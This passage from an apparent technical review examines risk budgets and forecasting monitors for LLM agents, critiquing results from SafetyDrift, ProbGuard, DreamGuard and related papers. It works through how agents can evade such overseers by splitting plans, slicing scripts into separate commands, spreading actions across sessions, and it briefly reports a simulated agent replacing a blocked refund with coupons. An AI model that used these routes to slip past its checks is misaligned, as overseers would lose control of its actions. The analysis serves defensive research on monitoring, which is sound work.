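The lower rows seem to be strong evidence for both the tail score and the shared budget, but some results are hard to explain. Replacing the tail with the average removed the whole benefit against direct injection and most of it against indirect injection. Without the shared budget, however, attacks succeeded more often than with no defence at all, which should not happen if the budget is the only thing missing.

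The effect of the weights is also suspiciously large. The weight on the worst outcome is only about 5% higher than the weight at the edge of the tail, so the unequal weights can raise the score by at most 2.5%. A change this small is unlikely to explain a rise in successful attacks from 45.2% to 62.5%. The researchers may have changed something else in that test.

The method also relies on a language model's ratings. When Pan and colleagues randomly corrupted 10% of the ratings, the success rate of attacks rose by less than half a percentage point, but the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 63.6% to 59.4%. An attacker who can write text that the rating model reads could cause errors that aren't random.

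### Every check passes and the run breaks its limit

Pan and colleagues' stated goal is to keep the spectral score of a run's total cost within the budget. In practice, they replace this limit with the check on each step. The paper does not prove that passing every check keeps the run within the budget, and the following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that a run can pass them all and still exceed it.

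For plan X, the database move that begins with a compatibility test, we score hours of downtime. The tail fraction is 10% and the budget is 1.2 hours. The weights are equal, so the spectral score is CVaR.

| Step | CVaR of the next step's cost | Remaining budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibility test | 0 | 1.2 | Allowed |
| Slow route, after a failed test | 1 | 1.2 | Allowed |
| Fast route, after a passed test | 1 | 1.2 | Allowed |

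The overseer allows every step in both branches, but the CVaR of the total cost, measured at the start, is 1.25, which is over the limit. The same happens for any budget above 1 and below 1.25. Chen's rule doesn't prevent this either if the overseer uses CVaR to set the charges, because it charges 0 for the test and 1 for each route, so the plan fits the budget.

This doesn't contradict subadditivity, because the second step's CVaR is 1.25 when measured at the start and 1 only after the test.

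The excess in plan X is small, but deducting only the losses that have occurred can lead to a much larger one. Suppose a command has a 1% chance of causing 10 hours of downtime. Its CVaR is 0.01 × 10/0.1 = 1, so it passes with a budget of 1.2. If no downtime occurs, nothing is deducted, so the budget stays at 1.2 and the agent may run the command again. An agent that plans to run it up to 100 times has a 63% chance of causing 10 hours of downtime, so the CVaR of the run is 10. An overseer that followed Chen's rule and deducted the charge of 1 in advance would block the second attempt.

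The actual system of Pan and colleagues partly avoids this because it deducts from the budget according to how dangerous a step looks, not how much harm it did. A risky command therefore uses some of the budget even if it does no damage, but harmless steps use it too. Reading a file uses 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 under the formula, so without any adjustment by the rating model, 50 such steps would exhaust the budget of 20. That may be enough for the short tasks in a benchmark, but it is far too little for a run of thousands of actions. Raising the budget to allow more reading would also allow a greater number of dangerous actions.

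### A budget that provably holds

Privacy research has a budget with a proven guarantee, even when each step depends on the results of earlier ones. Differential privacy is a way to answer questions about a dataset while limiting what the answers reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise. In its simplest form, each query has a limit, ε, on how much one person's data can change the logarithm of any answer's probability. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) studied analysts who choose both the next query and its ε after seeing earlier answers. It proved that an overseer can add up the ε values and stop before the sum exceeds the budget. A tighter formula exists for queries whose number and ε values are fixed in advance. For 10,000 queries with an ε of 0.001 each, addition gives 10, while the tighter formula gives about 1.05 if a failure probability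 of one in a million is acceptable. But the paper also showed that this formula is not valid as a stopping rule when the analyst can adapt the ε values. The data-sharing system in *PSI (Ψ)* (2016) therefore uses tighter accounting only within a batch of queries fixed in advance, and addition between batches. *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) improved on the first valid stopping rules, which had large constants. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proved that even exact accounting of each query's privacy loss generally fails as a stopping rule, although the failure is mild for the most widely used form of privacy.

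Bounds on privacy loss can simply be added because each holds for every possible answer, so their sum holds for every possible sequence of answers. CVaR, by contrast, is an average over a tail, and which outcomes belong to the tail changes as the run unfolds. The privacy system can also calculate its bounds exactly because it adds the noise itself. An overseer of an agent doesn't control what a command will do to a live server, so it has to estimate the risk of every action it approves.

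## Forecasting harm from the actions so far

A developer can get such estimates by labeling recorded runs according to whether each ended in a violation (an outcome that the safety rules forbid), then training a model to predict the label from the first part of a run. During a new run, the model updates its forecast after every action, and the overseer steps in when the forecast is too high.

The argument for this approach is mostly practical. The scores and budgets described so far require a size for every possible loss and a probability for every possible future, and nobody has these for a language-model agent. A forecast needs only recorded runs, each labeled by whether a violation occurred. If it reliably warns of violations before they happen, the overseer seems not to need a formal risk measure.

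A forecast can also catch harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) give the example of an agent summarising customer feedback for a team. It searches the customer database, reads some emails, saves them to a working file and sends the team a summary that still contains raw customer data. A check on each action alone would probably approve all four.

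### Forecasting from three facts about a run

SafetyDrift summarizes a run with three measures. Data exposure is the sensitivity of the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, on five levels from none to credentials. Tool power is the strongest capability it has used, on four levels from reading files to using the network. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo what the agent has done, on three levels. Data exposure and tool power can rise during a run but never fall.

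Twelve rules sort the 60 combinations of these levels into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. A run counts as violated once the agent has read sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible.

The forecast comes from a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of moving to each state depends only on the current state. "Violated" is an absorbing state, so a run that enters it can't leave. Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the probabilities by counting 2,375 moves between risk levels in 285 training runs.

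Write F(i, h) for the chance of a violation within h steps from level i, and P(i, j) for the probability of moving from level i to level j. Then

F(i, h) = the sum over all levels j of P(i, j) × F(j, h − 1),

where F(j, 0) is 1 if j is "violated" and 0 otherwise. From the mild level, an agent has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, where the one-step risk is 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps is therefore 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07, or about 24%. Within five steps it is 46%.

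Dhodapkar and Pishori look only five steps ahead because their chain has no state for a finished task. A simulated run can only continue or violate the rules, so it eventually violates them with probability 1 from every level. Of the 357 recorded runs, 171 ended without a violation.

The 357 runs came from Claude Sonnet working on 40 tasks in simulated environments, with an average of 8.3 steps per run. The monitor uses a separate chain for each of four types of task. On 72 test runs, it compared with simpler monitors as follows:

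| Monitor | Violations detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 94.7% | 11.8% |
| Model judging each step alone | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| Model judging with the last three actions | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| Keyword filter | 44.7% | 55.9% |

SafetyDrift's warnings came 3.7 steps before the violation on average, and each check took less than a hundredth of a millisecond.

### Task type may explain the result

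The four types of task differed enormously in how often they led to a violation:

| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flags every communication and data-handling run, and no others, would catch 180 of the 186 violations and flag only 20 of the 171 safe runs, without using any information about the agent's actions. The test set was a fifth of the data, with about the same mix of tasks and outcomes. On such a set, the rule would catch 36 of 38 violations (94.7%) and flag 4 of 34 safe runs (11.8%), exactly matching the monitor's results.

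This may be because the forecasts depended more on the type of task than on the current risk level. Whatever the current level, the five-step risk was between 56% and 67% in data-handling tasks and below 5% in the two technical categories. With a threshold of 50%, which is within the range Dhodapkar and Pishori found favourable, the monitor would flag every data-handling run and no technical run, whatever the agent did. They also tried a chain that uses the previous risk level as well as the current one, but the detection and false-alarm rates were identical.

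The type of task is useful information, and an owner could reasonably require approval for every outgoing email in a communication task. But these results don't show that the monitor can predict which data-handling runs will go wrong. The model judges, which did much worse, had no data on how often each type of task leads to a violation.

A related problem is that the labeling rules detect when the agent sends an email after reading sensitive data but don't check the email's contents. An agent that removed every personal detail before sending would still count as having leaked data, which may be why all 100 communication runs ended in a "violation".

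*PreAct-Bench* (2026) offers a fairer test by comparing good and bad runs on the same task. It has 1,000 synthetic runs in pairs, and one run in each pair has a hidden unethical aim. The monitor sees only the steps before the first openly unethical action. It is scored by F1, which combines the share of bad runs it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Flagging every run would score 0.667. Human reviewers averaged 0.907, and GPT-5.4, the strongest model the researchers could use under European data rules, reached 0.815. Both beat that baseline, so forecasting from early steps is possible even when good and bad runs share the same task.

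Half of the runs in this test are bad, which is far more than an overseer would see in practice. The researchers also calculated results for a rate of 8% bad runs. They required a monitor to miss at most 25% of bad runs and be right in at least 70% of its alarms. None of the models they tested met both conditions. All of GPT-5.4's alarms were correct, but it missed 31% of the bad runs. Gemma3-27B missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its alarms were false. The runs have between 5 and 10 steps, so the test gives no evidence about forecasts over thousands of actions.

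### Forecasting the rest of the run

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) also uses a Markov chain, but to forecast whether the agent will stay safe for the rest of the run. An expert first chooses yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is one state of the chain.

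ProbGuard estimates the probabilities from recorded runs and adds one imaginary observation of every physically possible move. A dangerous move that never occurred in those runs therefore gets a small probability instead of zero. When the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, the overseer either stops the run or warns the agent, telling it which rule is at risk and why.

Wang and colleagues tested this on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini:

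| Overseer's response | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs at the strictest threshold prevented almost all unsafe outcomes but also most of the work. Warning the agent instead preserved far more of the work. However, warnings change how the agent behaves, so the learned chain, which describes an agent without warnings, may no longer fit.

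In a driving simulator that does not use a language model, the method predicted every violation in seven scenarios. For one collision, the warning came 0.34 seconds ahead at a threshold of 0.3 and almost 24 seconds ahead at 0.7. The 0.3 threshold caused no false alarms, but the 0.7 threshold caused an alarm in every safe scenario.

Each chain came from only 30 recorded runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that their strongest guarantee for the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even then, the guarantee would allow an error of ten percentage points, much larger than the probability of a rare disaster.

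### A learned summary and two warning signals

Choosing the right facts by hand is difficult when an agent has many tools. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a recurrent neural network that learns what to remember. The network keeps a fixed-size summary of the run and updates it after every step, so a check does not take longer as the run grows. Before the agent acts, the network predicts what the summary would be after the proposed action and derives two signals from this prediction.

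The immediate signal estimates whether the proposed action would cause harm. The early-warning signal predicts harm that is a few steps away. During training, its target is 1 at the harmful step and the step before it, 0.51 two steps before and 0.26 three steps before. Any earlier step has a target of 0, even if the agent made the mistake that led to the harm there.

DreamGuard averages the early-warning signal over recent steps and combines it with the immediate signal, so either can trigger an alarm. It blocks an action if the immediate signal is very high and holds it for review if the combined score is high.

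If a monitor had a 1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independently of the others, a safe run of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one. Lin and colleagues therefore record the highest score that each safe run reaches at any step, and choose a threshold that only a set fraction of these runs exceed. This limits the share of safe runs that trigger a false alarm, provided that new runs resemble the old ones in content and length.

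They trained the network and set the thresholds on SafetyDrift runs, then used the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, which mostly contain immediate dangers such as attacks on the agent:

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms | Average warning (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 3.63 |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 0.33 |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 0.27 |
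| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 0.61 |

The SafetyDrift result is the best of the four, but it apparently comes from only 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. All the detection and false-alarm percentages that Lin and colleagues report on SafetyDrift are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that DreamGuard missed one unsafe run and flagged one safe run. The rule based only on the type of task would flag about three of the safe runs. DreamGuard also receives the task instruction, so it could have learned a similar rule.

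The false-alarm rate was almost eight times as high on AgentDojo as on SafetyDrift. A competing guardrail, AgentDoG-1.5, detected nearly the same share of unsafe AgentDojo runs (76.6%) with a lower false-alarm rate (19.6%). Thresholds from one kind of work evidently do not carry over to another, and neither did the risk budgets in Chen's experiments.

Lin and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, but only on ASSE-Security:

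| Version | Unsafe runs detected | False alarms | Warned before the harmful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 77.2% | 9.8% | 34.8% |
| No recurrent summary | 100% | 73.7% | 61.7% |
| No immediate signal | 37.5% | 7.1% | 13.0% |
| No early-warning signal | 83.4% | 24.9% | 25.8% |
| No averaging over recent steps | 70.1% | 10.9% | 34.2% |

The immediate signal accounts for most of the system's performance. The early-warning signal also seems to help, but removing it changed both detection and false alarms, so its effect is hard to separate from a change in how easily the system raises an alarm. Averaging over recent steps made almost no difference to early warnings. It might matter more on SafetyDrift, where danger builds slowly, but the researchers did not repeat the comparison there.

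### Whether forecasts make agents safer

In a live test on 100 cases with a GPT-5.1 agent, DreamGuard raised the share of unsafe cases that ended safely from 18.75% to 72.9%. The share of harmless tasks completed fell only from 94.2% to 90.4%. This result shows that the whole system works, but not whether the forecasts are the reason.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents working without forecasts, with forecasts as advice, and with forecasts that could block an action. The agents were built on four models. On digital office tasks, blocking improved compliance with safety rules for all four models but used about six times as many tokens. Advice improved compliance for two models and reduced it for the other two. On household tasks, blocking increased the share of tasks completed safely for only one model.

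When Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the forecasts, some of the safety gains remained. An agent may become more careful simply because an interruption prompts it to reconsider. To find out whether a forecast is useful, a developer should therefore compare it with an equally frequent interruption that contains no information.

### What a yes-or-no forecast leaves out

To compare forecasts with the earlier scores, give a run a loss of 1 if it ever causes a violation and 0 if it does not. The probability of a violation is then the average loss. If pₜ is this probability at step t, and Eₜ the average given everything known at that step, the law of iterated expectations gives

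pₜ = Eₜ[pₜ₊₁].

If one plan is more likely than another to cause a violation in every later situation, it is also more likely to cause one now, so the forecast is time-consistent. ProbGuard aims to produce this kind of forecast.

Advocates of forecasting are right that a formal risk measure adds little if all violations are equally bad. The CVaR of a yes-or-no loss is the probability of a violation divided by the tail fraction, up to a maximum of 1. The exponential score also depends only on that probability and rises with it. Both measures therefore rank plans in the same order as the probability does, except that CVaR gives the same score to all plans whose probability reaches or exceeds the tail fraction.

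But violations differ greatly in size. Such a forecast scores a plan with a 2% chance of one hour of downtime as twice as risky as a plan with a 1% chance of 1,000 hours. Forecasting the average loss would correct this ranking, but an average can still hide rare, severe losses, which is why Pan and colleagues use a tail score. A forecaster could instead estimate the probabilities of losing more than 1 hour, more than 10, more than 100 and so on. Each of these is a time-consistent forecast, and together they approximate the loss distribution needed to compute a risk measure. But the largest losses are also the rarest, so their probabilities are the hardest to calibrate.

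A yes-or-no forecast is also useless after the first violation. Once an agent has leaked one customer's address, the probability that the run contains a violation is 100%, whether the agent then stops or publishes the whole database.

### A horizon that moves with the run

SafetyDrift forecasts over the next five steps, and the targets for DreamGuard's early-warning signal reach back three steps. The monitor in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) forecasts violations within the next three steps. Each horizon moves forward with the run, so the forecast at the next step concerns a different event.

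Suppose every step carries an independent 1% risk of a violation. The forecast risk over the next five steps is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%, and it stays there as long as at least five steps are left, so an overseer with a 5% limit never intervenes. Each forecast is correct for its own five steps, but the chance of at least one violation during the run is about 50% after 69 steps and 87% after 200.

A moving horizon can also reverse the ranking of two plans. Under plan A, the agent collects customer records for five steps and sends them out at the sixth, with a 50% chance of a leak. Under plan B, the only danger is a 10% chance of a leak at the third step. At the start, the five-step forecast is 0% for plan A and 10% for plan B, so the overseer chooses plan A. After one harmless step, the forecast includes the sixth step, so it rises to 50% for plan A and stays at 10% for plan B. The overseer now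 prefers plan B, a switch it could have predicted at the start.

A forecast with a limited horizon avoids this problem if its end point stays fixed. "A violation by step 200" is the same event at step 1 and at step 150, so its probability is time-consistent up to step 200. In SafetyDrift's short runs, five steps often cover most of the remaining work, so a moving horizon is less of a problem.

Developers may prefer short horizons because distant harm is harder to predict. Zhao and colleagues found that forecasts of violations became much less reliable several steps ahead. But a forecast for the whole run is not hopeless. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, trained a small recurrent network to predict whether an agent would fail its task, either within three steps or at any later time. They set thresholds from the highest score of each successful run, as DreamGuard does, aiming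 for 10% false alarms:

| Benchmark | Failures detected, three-step horizon | Failures detected, no time limit | Run remaining at warning, three-step horizon | Run remaining at warning, no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 51% | 66% | 4% | 40% |
| τ²-Bench | 99.7% | 88% | 17% | 55% |
| SkillsBench | 74% | 70% | 6% | 56% |
| TerminalBench | 96% | 88% | 22% | 62% |

The last two columns are averages over all failed runs, counting runs that got no warning as zero. Removing the time limit reduced detection on three of the four benchmarks, but the warnings came much earlier. False alarms stayed between 7% and 12% in all these tests.

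Task failure differs from harm and is much more common. Between a third and three quarters of the runs failed. Every task in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the network may partly have learned which tasks are difficult. Huang and colleagues did not measure performance on new tasks or new agents.

### Evidence that fades

A forecast for the whole run is time-consistent only if the overseer also keeps all the evidence that bears on it, because the law of iterated expectations requires each new forecast to use at least as much information as the last. If the overseer forgets something, the forecast can fall even though the danger hasn't changed.

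Old scores soon have little effect on DreamGuard's two averages. One is an exponential moving average, which multiplies its old value by a factor β at each step and adds 1 − β times the newest score. Lin and colleagues tried values of β up to 0.80. At that value, a single score of 1 followed by zeros contributes 0.2 to the average at first, about 0.02 after ten more steps and about 0.002 after twenty. The other average covers at most the last four scores. If an agent reads a password at step 10 and could leak it at step 500, neither average will still usefully reflect the score from step 10.

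The recurrent summary could in principle retain the password, but the training targets do little to encourage a high score more than three steps before the harm. In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, an agent has to update a vulnerable software package. The combined score rises to 0.34 when the agent reads the vulnerability report, then falls to 0.005 over the next four steps. It jumps to 0.92 only when the agent proposes the action labeled harmful, so the overseer stops that action but gets no advance warning. The action is a request to the public index of Python packages, which an agent would normally need to make when updating a package.

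SafetyDrift has the opposite problem, because its levels of data exposure and tool power never fall. Over thousands of actions, most agents will read something sensitive and use the network. After that, both levels are practically fixed, and the monitor can hardly distinguish a careful agent from a careless one.

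## What splitting a plan does to each score

When an overseer blocks a large action, an agent can often get the same result through several smaller ones, as Chen's simulated agent did when it replaced a blocked refund with coupons. This can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to evade the overseer, because agents normally work in small steps and submit them one at a time.

Plan X, the database move that begins with a compatibility test, exceeds a CVaR limit of 1.2 when the overseer scores it as a whole, but each of its steps passes. If time inconsistency caused this difference, a time-consistent score would remove the advantage of splitting the plan.

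A plan can fail as a whole even though each part passes, and this can happen for four reasons. The limit may reset at every step. The harm may come only from a combination of steps. The agent may spread its actions over accounts that nobody adds together. Or the overseer may score the run again midway with the same tail fraction, which is time inconsistency in the strict sense and the only one of the four problems that a consistent score removes.

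### Limits that start again at every step

Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each with an independent 1% chance of a harm of size 1. At a tail fraction of 5%, the VaR of each step is 0, because its chance of harm is below 5%. But the chance of at least one harm in the run is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%, so the VaR of the whole run is 1.

VaR handles splitting especially badly, but other scores have the same problem. An overseer that limits the average loss to 0.05 lets every step through. Each step has an average loss of 0.01, but the whole run has an average loss of 0.1. With γ = 1, the exponential score is 0.017 for each step and 0.17 for the run. Both scores are time-consistent, but the agent still gets past the limit because the limit resets at every step.

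The remedy for splitting is to keep a running total of the parts' scores, which works only if they add up to at least the score of the whole plan. Average losses add up exactly. VaRs can add up to too little, since ten parts can each have a VaR of zero when the whole plan's VaR is above zero. The CVaRs of the parts always add up to at least the CVaR of the whole, provided the overseer computes all of them using only what was known at the start of the run.

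To see why, write the loss of the run as A + B, where A comes from the first half and B from the second. Take the worst 5% of runs, ranked by total loss. The CVaR of the run is the average of A over those runs plus the average of B over the same runs. No 5% of runs can have a higher average of A than A's own worst 5%, so the first of these averages is at most the CVaR of A. The same goes for B. Therefore

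CVaR(A + B) ≤ CVaR(A) + CVaR(B),

and the argument extends to any number of parts.

The inequality also follows from two axioms listed in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian). By positive homogeneity, the CVaR of A + B is twice the CVaR of (A + B)/2. By convexity, the CVaR of (A + B)/2 is at most the average of the CVaRs of A and B. The exponential score is also convex, but doubling a loss can more than double its score, so the first step fails for it.

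In the ten-step run, each step has a CVaR of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, so the steps add up to 2, while the CVaR of the run is 1.09. The sum would be exactly right if all ten harms came from one misunderstanding and so occurred together or not at all, because the run would then have a 1% chance of losing 10 and a CVaR of 0.01 × 10/0.05 = 2. An overseer that doesn't know whether the agent's mistakes share a cause can therefore rely on the sum.

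The exponential score lacks this protection. If the harms share a cause, the score of the whole run rises from 0.17 to 5.4, but the ten steps' separate scores, calculated at the start, still add up to 0.17. The overseer therefore has to update each step's score for what has already happened. Once the first step has gone wrong, harm at the next step is certain, so that step scores 1, which exceeds a budget of 0.5 and stops the run.

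For CVaR, updating has the opposite effect, and the guarantee no longer holds. When the overseer updates, the two steps of plan X score 0 and then 1, for a total of 1, which is less than the whole plan's score of 1.25.

### Harm that no single step carries

A running total doesn't help when each step is harmless on its own. Suppose an agent preparing a report puts a list of employees' names and staff numbers in a shared folder, then later adds a table of salaries by staff number. Neither file alone reveals what anyone earns, but together they reveal everyone's pay. If the overseer scores each upload as though it were the only one, both get zero under every score described so far.

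Subadditivity doesn't help here because it concerns sums of losses, and the loss from this run is greater than the sum of the losses the steps would cause on their own. A time-consistent score doesn't help either, since it will keep returning zero if the overseer leaves the first file out of its description of the situation.

The overseer needs memory. If it takes the first file into account when it scores the second, the second upload leads to a near-certain loss, and even the plain average shows the danger. Lin and colleagues designed DreamGuard's recurrent summary partly for actions that look harmless on their own but contribute to a hazardous outcome. Dhodapkar and Pishori's monitor also tracks an agent's accumulated access to data and tools, but it records only how sensitive the data were, so it can't detect that two particular files fit together.

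The no-splitting theorem in Chen's *Foundations* paper also depends on such a memory, and Chen concedes that naive designs lack it by default.

An overseer that remembers earlier steps assigns the whole loss to whichever step completes the combination. If the agent had uploaded the salaries first, the overseer would have allowed them and blocked the names. That is acceptable if the overseer controls the last step. But if a colleague may add the list of names next week, the overseer has to include that possibility when it scores the salary table, so it needs to forecast what other people will do as well as record what the agent has done.

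### Scoring again midway

Time inconsistency matters when the overseer has all the relevant facts but changes its ranking of plans during the run. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example that complements plan X. Its outcomes are rewards, which can be converted to losses by subtracting each one from 2.

In 90% of runs, nothing goes wrong. In the other 10%, the agent reaches a point where it must choose between a certain loss of 2 and a gamble that loses 4 with probability 10% and 1 otherwise. At a tail fraction of 10%, the CVaRs are:

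| When the overseer computes CVaR | Certain loss | Gamble | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 1.3 | Gamble |
| When the agent has to choose | 2 | 4 | Certain loss |

Measured from the start, the worst tenth of runs are exactly those that reach the choice, so the gamble scores 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3. Once the agent reaches the choice, an overseer that still uses 10% counts only the worst tenth of those runs. That tenth always loses 4, so the gamble now scores 4. The correct tail fraction at that point is 100%, because every run that reaches the choice belongs to the original tail.

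Re-scoring makes the overseer stricter in Gagne and Dayan's example and more lenient in plan X. Splitting helps the agent only when re-scoring is more lenient. The agent can get plan X past the limit by requesting the test first and then a route once it knows the result. In Gagne and Dayan's example, splitting hurts the agent, because an overseer with a limit of 1.5 approves the gamble at the start and then blocks both options when the agent has to choose.

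Gagne and Dayan also simulated a longer problem. An agent on a grid gains 3 for leaving on the right, loses 2 for leaving on the left and loses 15 if it falls off the bottom. Any move may push it down a row, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. At a tail fraction of 18%, a planner that precommits to the CVaR calculated at the start heads right from every square. A planner that re-scores at every step also starts out to the right but turns back if it slips to a lower row. One that uses recursive CVaR goes left immediately. At lower and higher tail fractions, the three behave more alike.

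Precommitment, recursive CVaR and the exponential score all prevent the reversal, though recursive CVaR does so by giving plan X the lower score of 1 from the start.

### A consistent score can still reward slicing

Recursive CVaR depends on where one step ends and the next begins. Suppose the agent puts plan X into a single script that runs the compatibility test and selects the route. If the overseer treats the script as one step, it applies CVaR once, and the score is 1.25. If the agent submits the test and the route as separate commands, the recursive score is 1. The final losses and their probabilities are the same in both cases, but an overseer with a limit of 1.2 blocks the script and allows the commands.

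Splitting a plan can also raise its score. A 1% chance of losing 1, decided in one step, scores 0.01/0.1 = 0.1. Suppose instead that a warning appears with probability 10%, and the loss can occur only after a warning, again with probability 10%. After a warning, the worst tenth of outcomes consists entirely of losses, so the score is 1. At the start, the worst tenth consists entirely of warnings, each of which scores 1, so the score is also 1.

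In a variant of their example, Gagne and Dayan add a loss of 7 that occurs only after four 10% chances in a row, or once in 10,000 runs. Recursive CVaR at a tail fraction of 10% scores this risk as a full loss of 7 at the start, so the planner accepts a certain loss of 6 to avoid it.

This may suggest that slicing mostly makes a recursive score too cautious. Managers who spoke to Iancu and colleagues had the same impression of such scores. But the opposite can happen with an ordinary series of small risks. Suppose each of ten commands has an independent 1% chance of destroying a database, a loss of 1 that can occur only once. As a single script, the commands have a 9.6% chance of causing the loss, so the CVaR is 0.956. If the agent submits them separately and the remaining commands score V, one more command in front of them gives

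(0.01 × 1 + 0.09 × V)/0.1 = 0.1 + 0.9V.

Repeating this ten times from V = 0 gives 1 − 0.9^10, or 0.651. With a limit of 0.8, the overseer would block the script but let the agent start running the same ten commands one by one.

The exponential score, here with γ = 1, does not change in any of these cases:

| Plan | CVaR as one step | Recursive CVaR when split | Exponential score, whole or split |
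|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X, in two steps | 1.25 | 1 | 0.703 |
| 1% chance of losing 1, in two stages | 0.1 | 1 | 0.017 |
| Ten 1% chances of the same loss, in ten steps | 0.956 | 0.651 | 0.152 |

In the second row, for instance, the exponential score after a warning is log(0.9 + 0.1 × e) = 0.159. Before the warning it is log(0.9 + 0.1 × e^0.159) = 0.017, the same as for a single step. The plain average also stays the same when the plan is split. Under the conditions of Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem, only the exponential family, which includes the average and the worst case, has this property.

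Iancu and colleagues prove that repeating a risk measure at every step can overstate or understate the risk compared with applying it once. They also show that using CVaR at one stage and the average at the others never gives more than the static CVaR. Combining CVaR with the worst case is sure to give at least the static CVaR only if the worst case comes at the last stage. For plan X, taking the worst case after the test gives 1 in one branch and 2 in the other, so the CVaR at the start is 2, above the static CVaR of 1.25. Taking the worst case over the test result and CVaR after it gives 1, which is below the static CVaR.

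An overseer could also keep recursive CVaR but fix the checkpoints in advance instead of letting the agent choose the steps. With one checkpoint before each change to a production system, for example, the agent couldn't lower its score by dividing a script into more commands. The score would still depend on which checkpoints the overseer chose.

### Accounts that nobody adds up

An agent or its operator can also divide work among several sessions, accounts or helper agents. Suppose the first $50 of refunds in each session adds nothing to the risk score. If each session starts its own total, ten sessions can give away $500 without raising any score. Each overseer may correctly compute the risk of its own session, but changing the risk measure won't give it any information about the other nine.

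Chen's paper on gaming-resistant contracts deals with this by pooling everything under common control, including sessions, related companies and proxy agents. The charge then depends only on the total new exposure, so dividing that exposure among sessions can't reduce the charge.

A badly chosen charging function could make the charge for a pooled account lower than the total for separate accounts. If the charge is ten times the square root of the exposure, four separate refunds of $100 add up to a charge of 400, but a pooled exposure of $400 has a charge of only 200. Chen therefore also proposes a stricter variant that uses the larger of the pooled charge and the separate total.

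The calculation is just addition, but it requires knowing which sessions belong together. This attribution is the difficult part, and Chen's theorem assumes it. Common control must be observable under the contract, and the operator must be unable to avoid attribution by renaming an action or using a proxy. In practice, this might require a verified identity for every operator and a record of which agent started which helper.

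If the insurer settles the pooled account at the end of the month, the operator pays the right charge, but only after the refunds have gone out. To block the refunds, the overseer has to deduct each charge from a shared budget before the action happens.

The table compares the scores on all four causes. The entries under restarting limits describe what happens if the overseer adds the scores up.

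| Score | Restarting limits | Combined harm | Re-scoring midway | Separate accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Total is exact | Needs memory | No reversal | Needs pooling |
| VaR | Total can be too low | Needs memory | Can reverse | Needs pooling |
| Static CVaR, fixed at the start | Total is never too low | Needs memory | No reversal | Needs pooling |
| CVaR re-scored midway | Total can be too low | Needs memory | Can reverse | Needs pooling |
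| Recursive CVaR | Total limits the recursive score, not the static CVaR | Needs memory | No reversal, but slicing changes the score | Needs pooling |
| Exponential score | Total works if each score is up to date | Needs memory | No reversal | Needs pooling |
| Pooled budget | Depends on the score behind the charges | Needs memory | Depends on the score behind the charges | Covers the accounts it includes |

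The columns for combined harm and separate accounts are almost uniform because they concern what the overseer knows, and a risk measure only turns that knowledge into a number.

### How banks count cash deposits

Splitting has been a problem in banking law for decades. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 under *§ 1010.311 Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. A customer who wants to avoid a report has a reason to split a large deposit into several smaller ones.

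The first defence is pooling. Under the eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, all of a bank's domestic branches count together. Several cash transactions count as one if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person and they bring in, or pay out, more than $10,000 in one business day. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count towards the next business day. A customer with $18,000 in cash would be treated as follows:

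| How the customer deposits $18,000 | Does a bank have to report it as a large cash transaction? |
|---|---|
| One deposit | Yes |
| $9,000 at each of two branches of one bank on the same day | Yes, if the bank knows both are by or for the same person |
| $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Wednesday at one bank | No |
| $9,000 at each of two unrelated banks on the same day | No |

The Monday and Wednesday deposits escape the limit because it resets each day. The deposits at unrelated banks escape it because neither bank counts the other's transactions. Even a single bank can add deposits together only if it knows whose money it is.

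The law covers these gaps by making structuring a crime, and the eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions* also prohibits it by regulation. Its definition covers cash transactions of any amount, at one or more institutions and on one or more days, if they are meant to evade the reporting rules. This applies even if no single bank receives more than $10,000 on any day. The U.S. Code's *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum prison sentence of five years, or ten if the offender is also breaking another US law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

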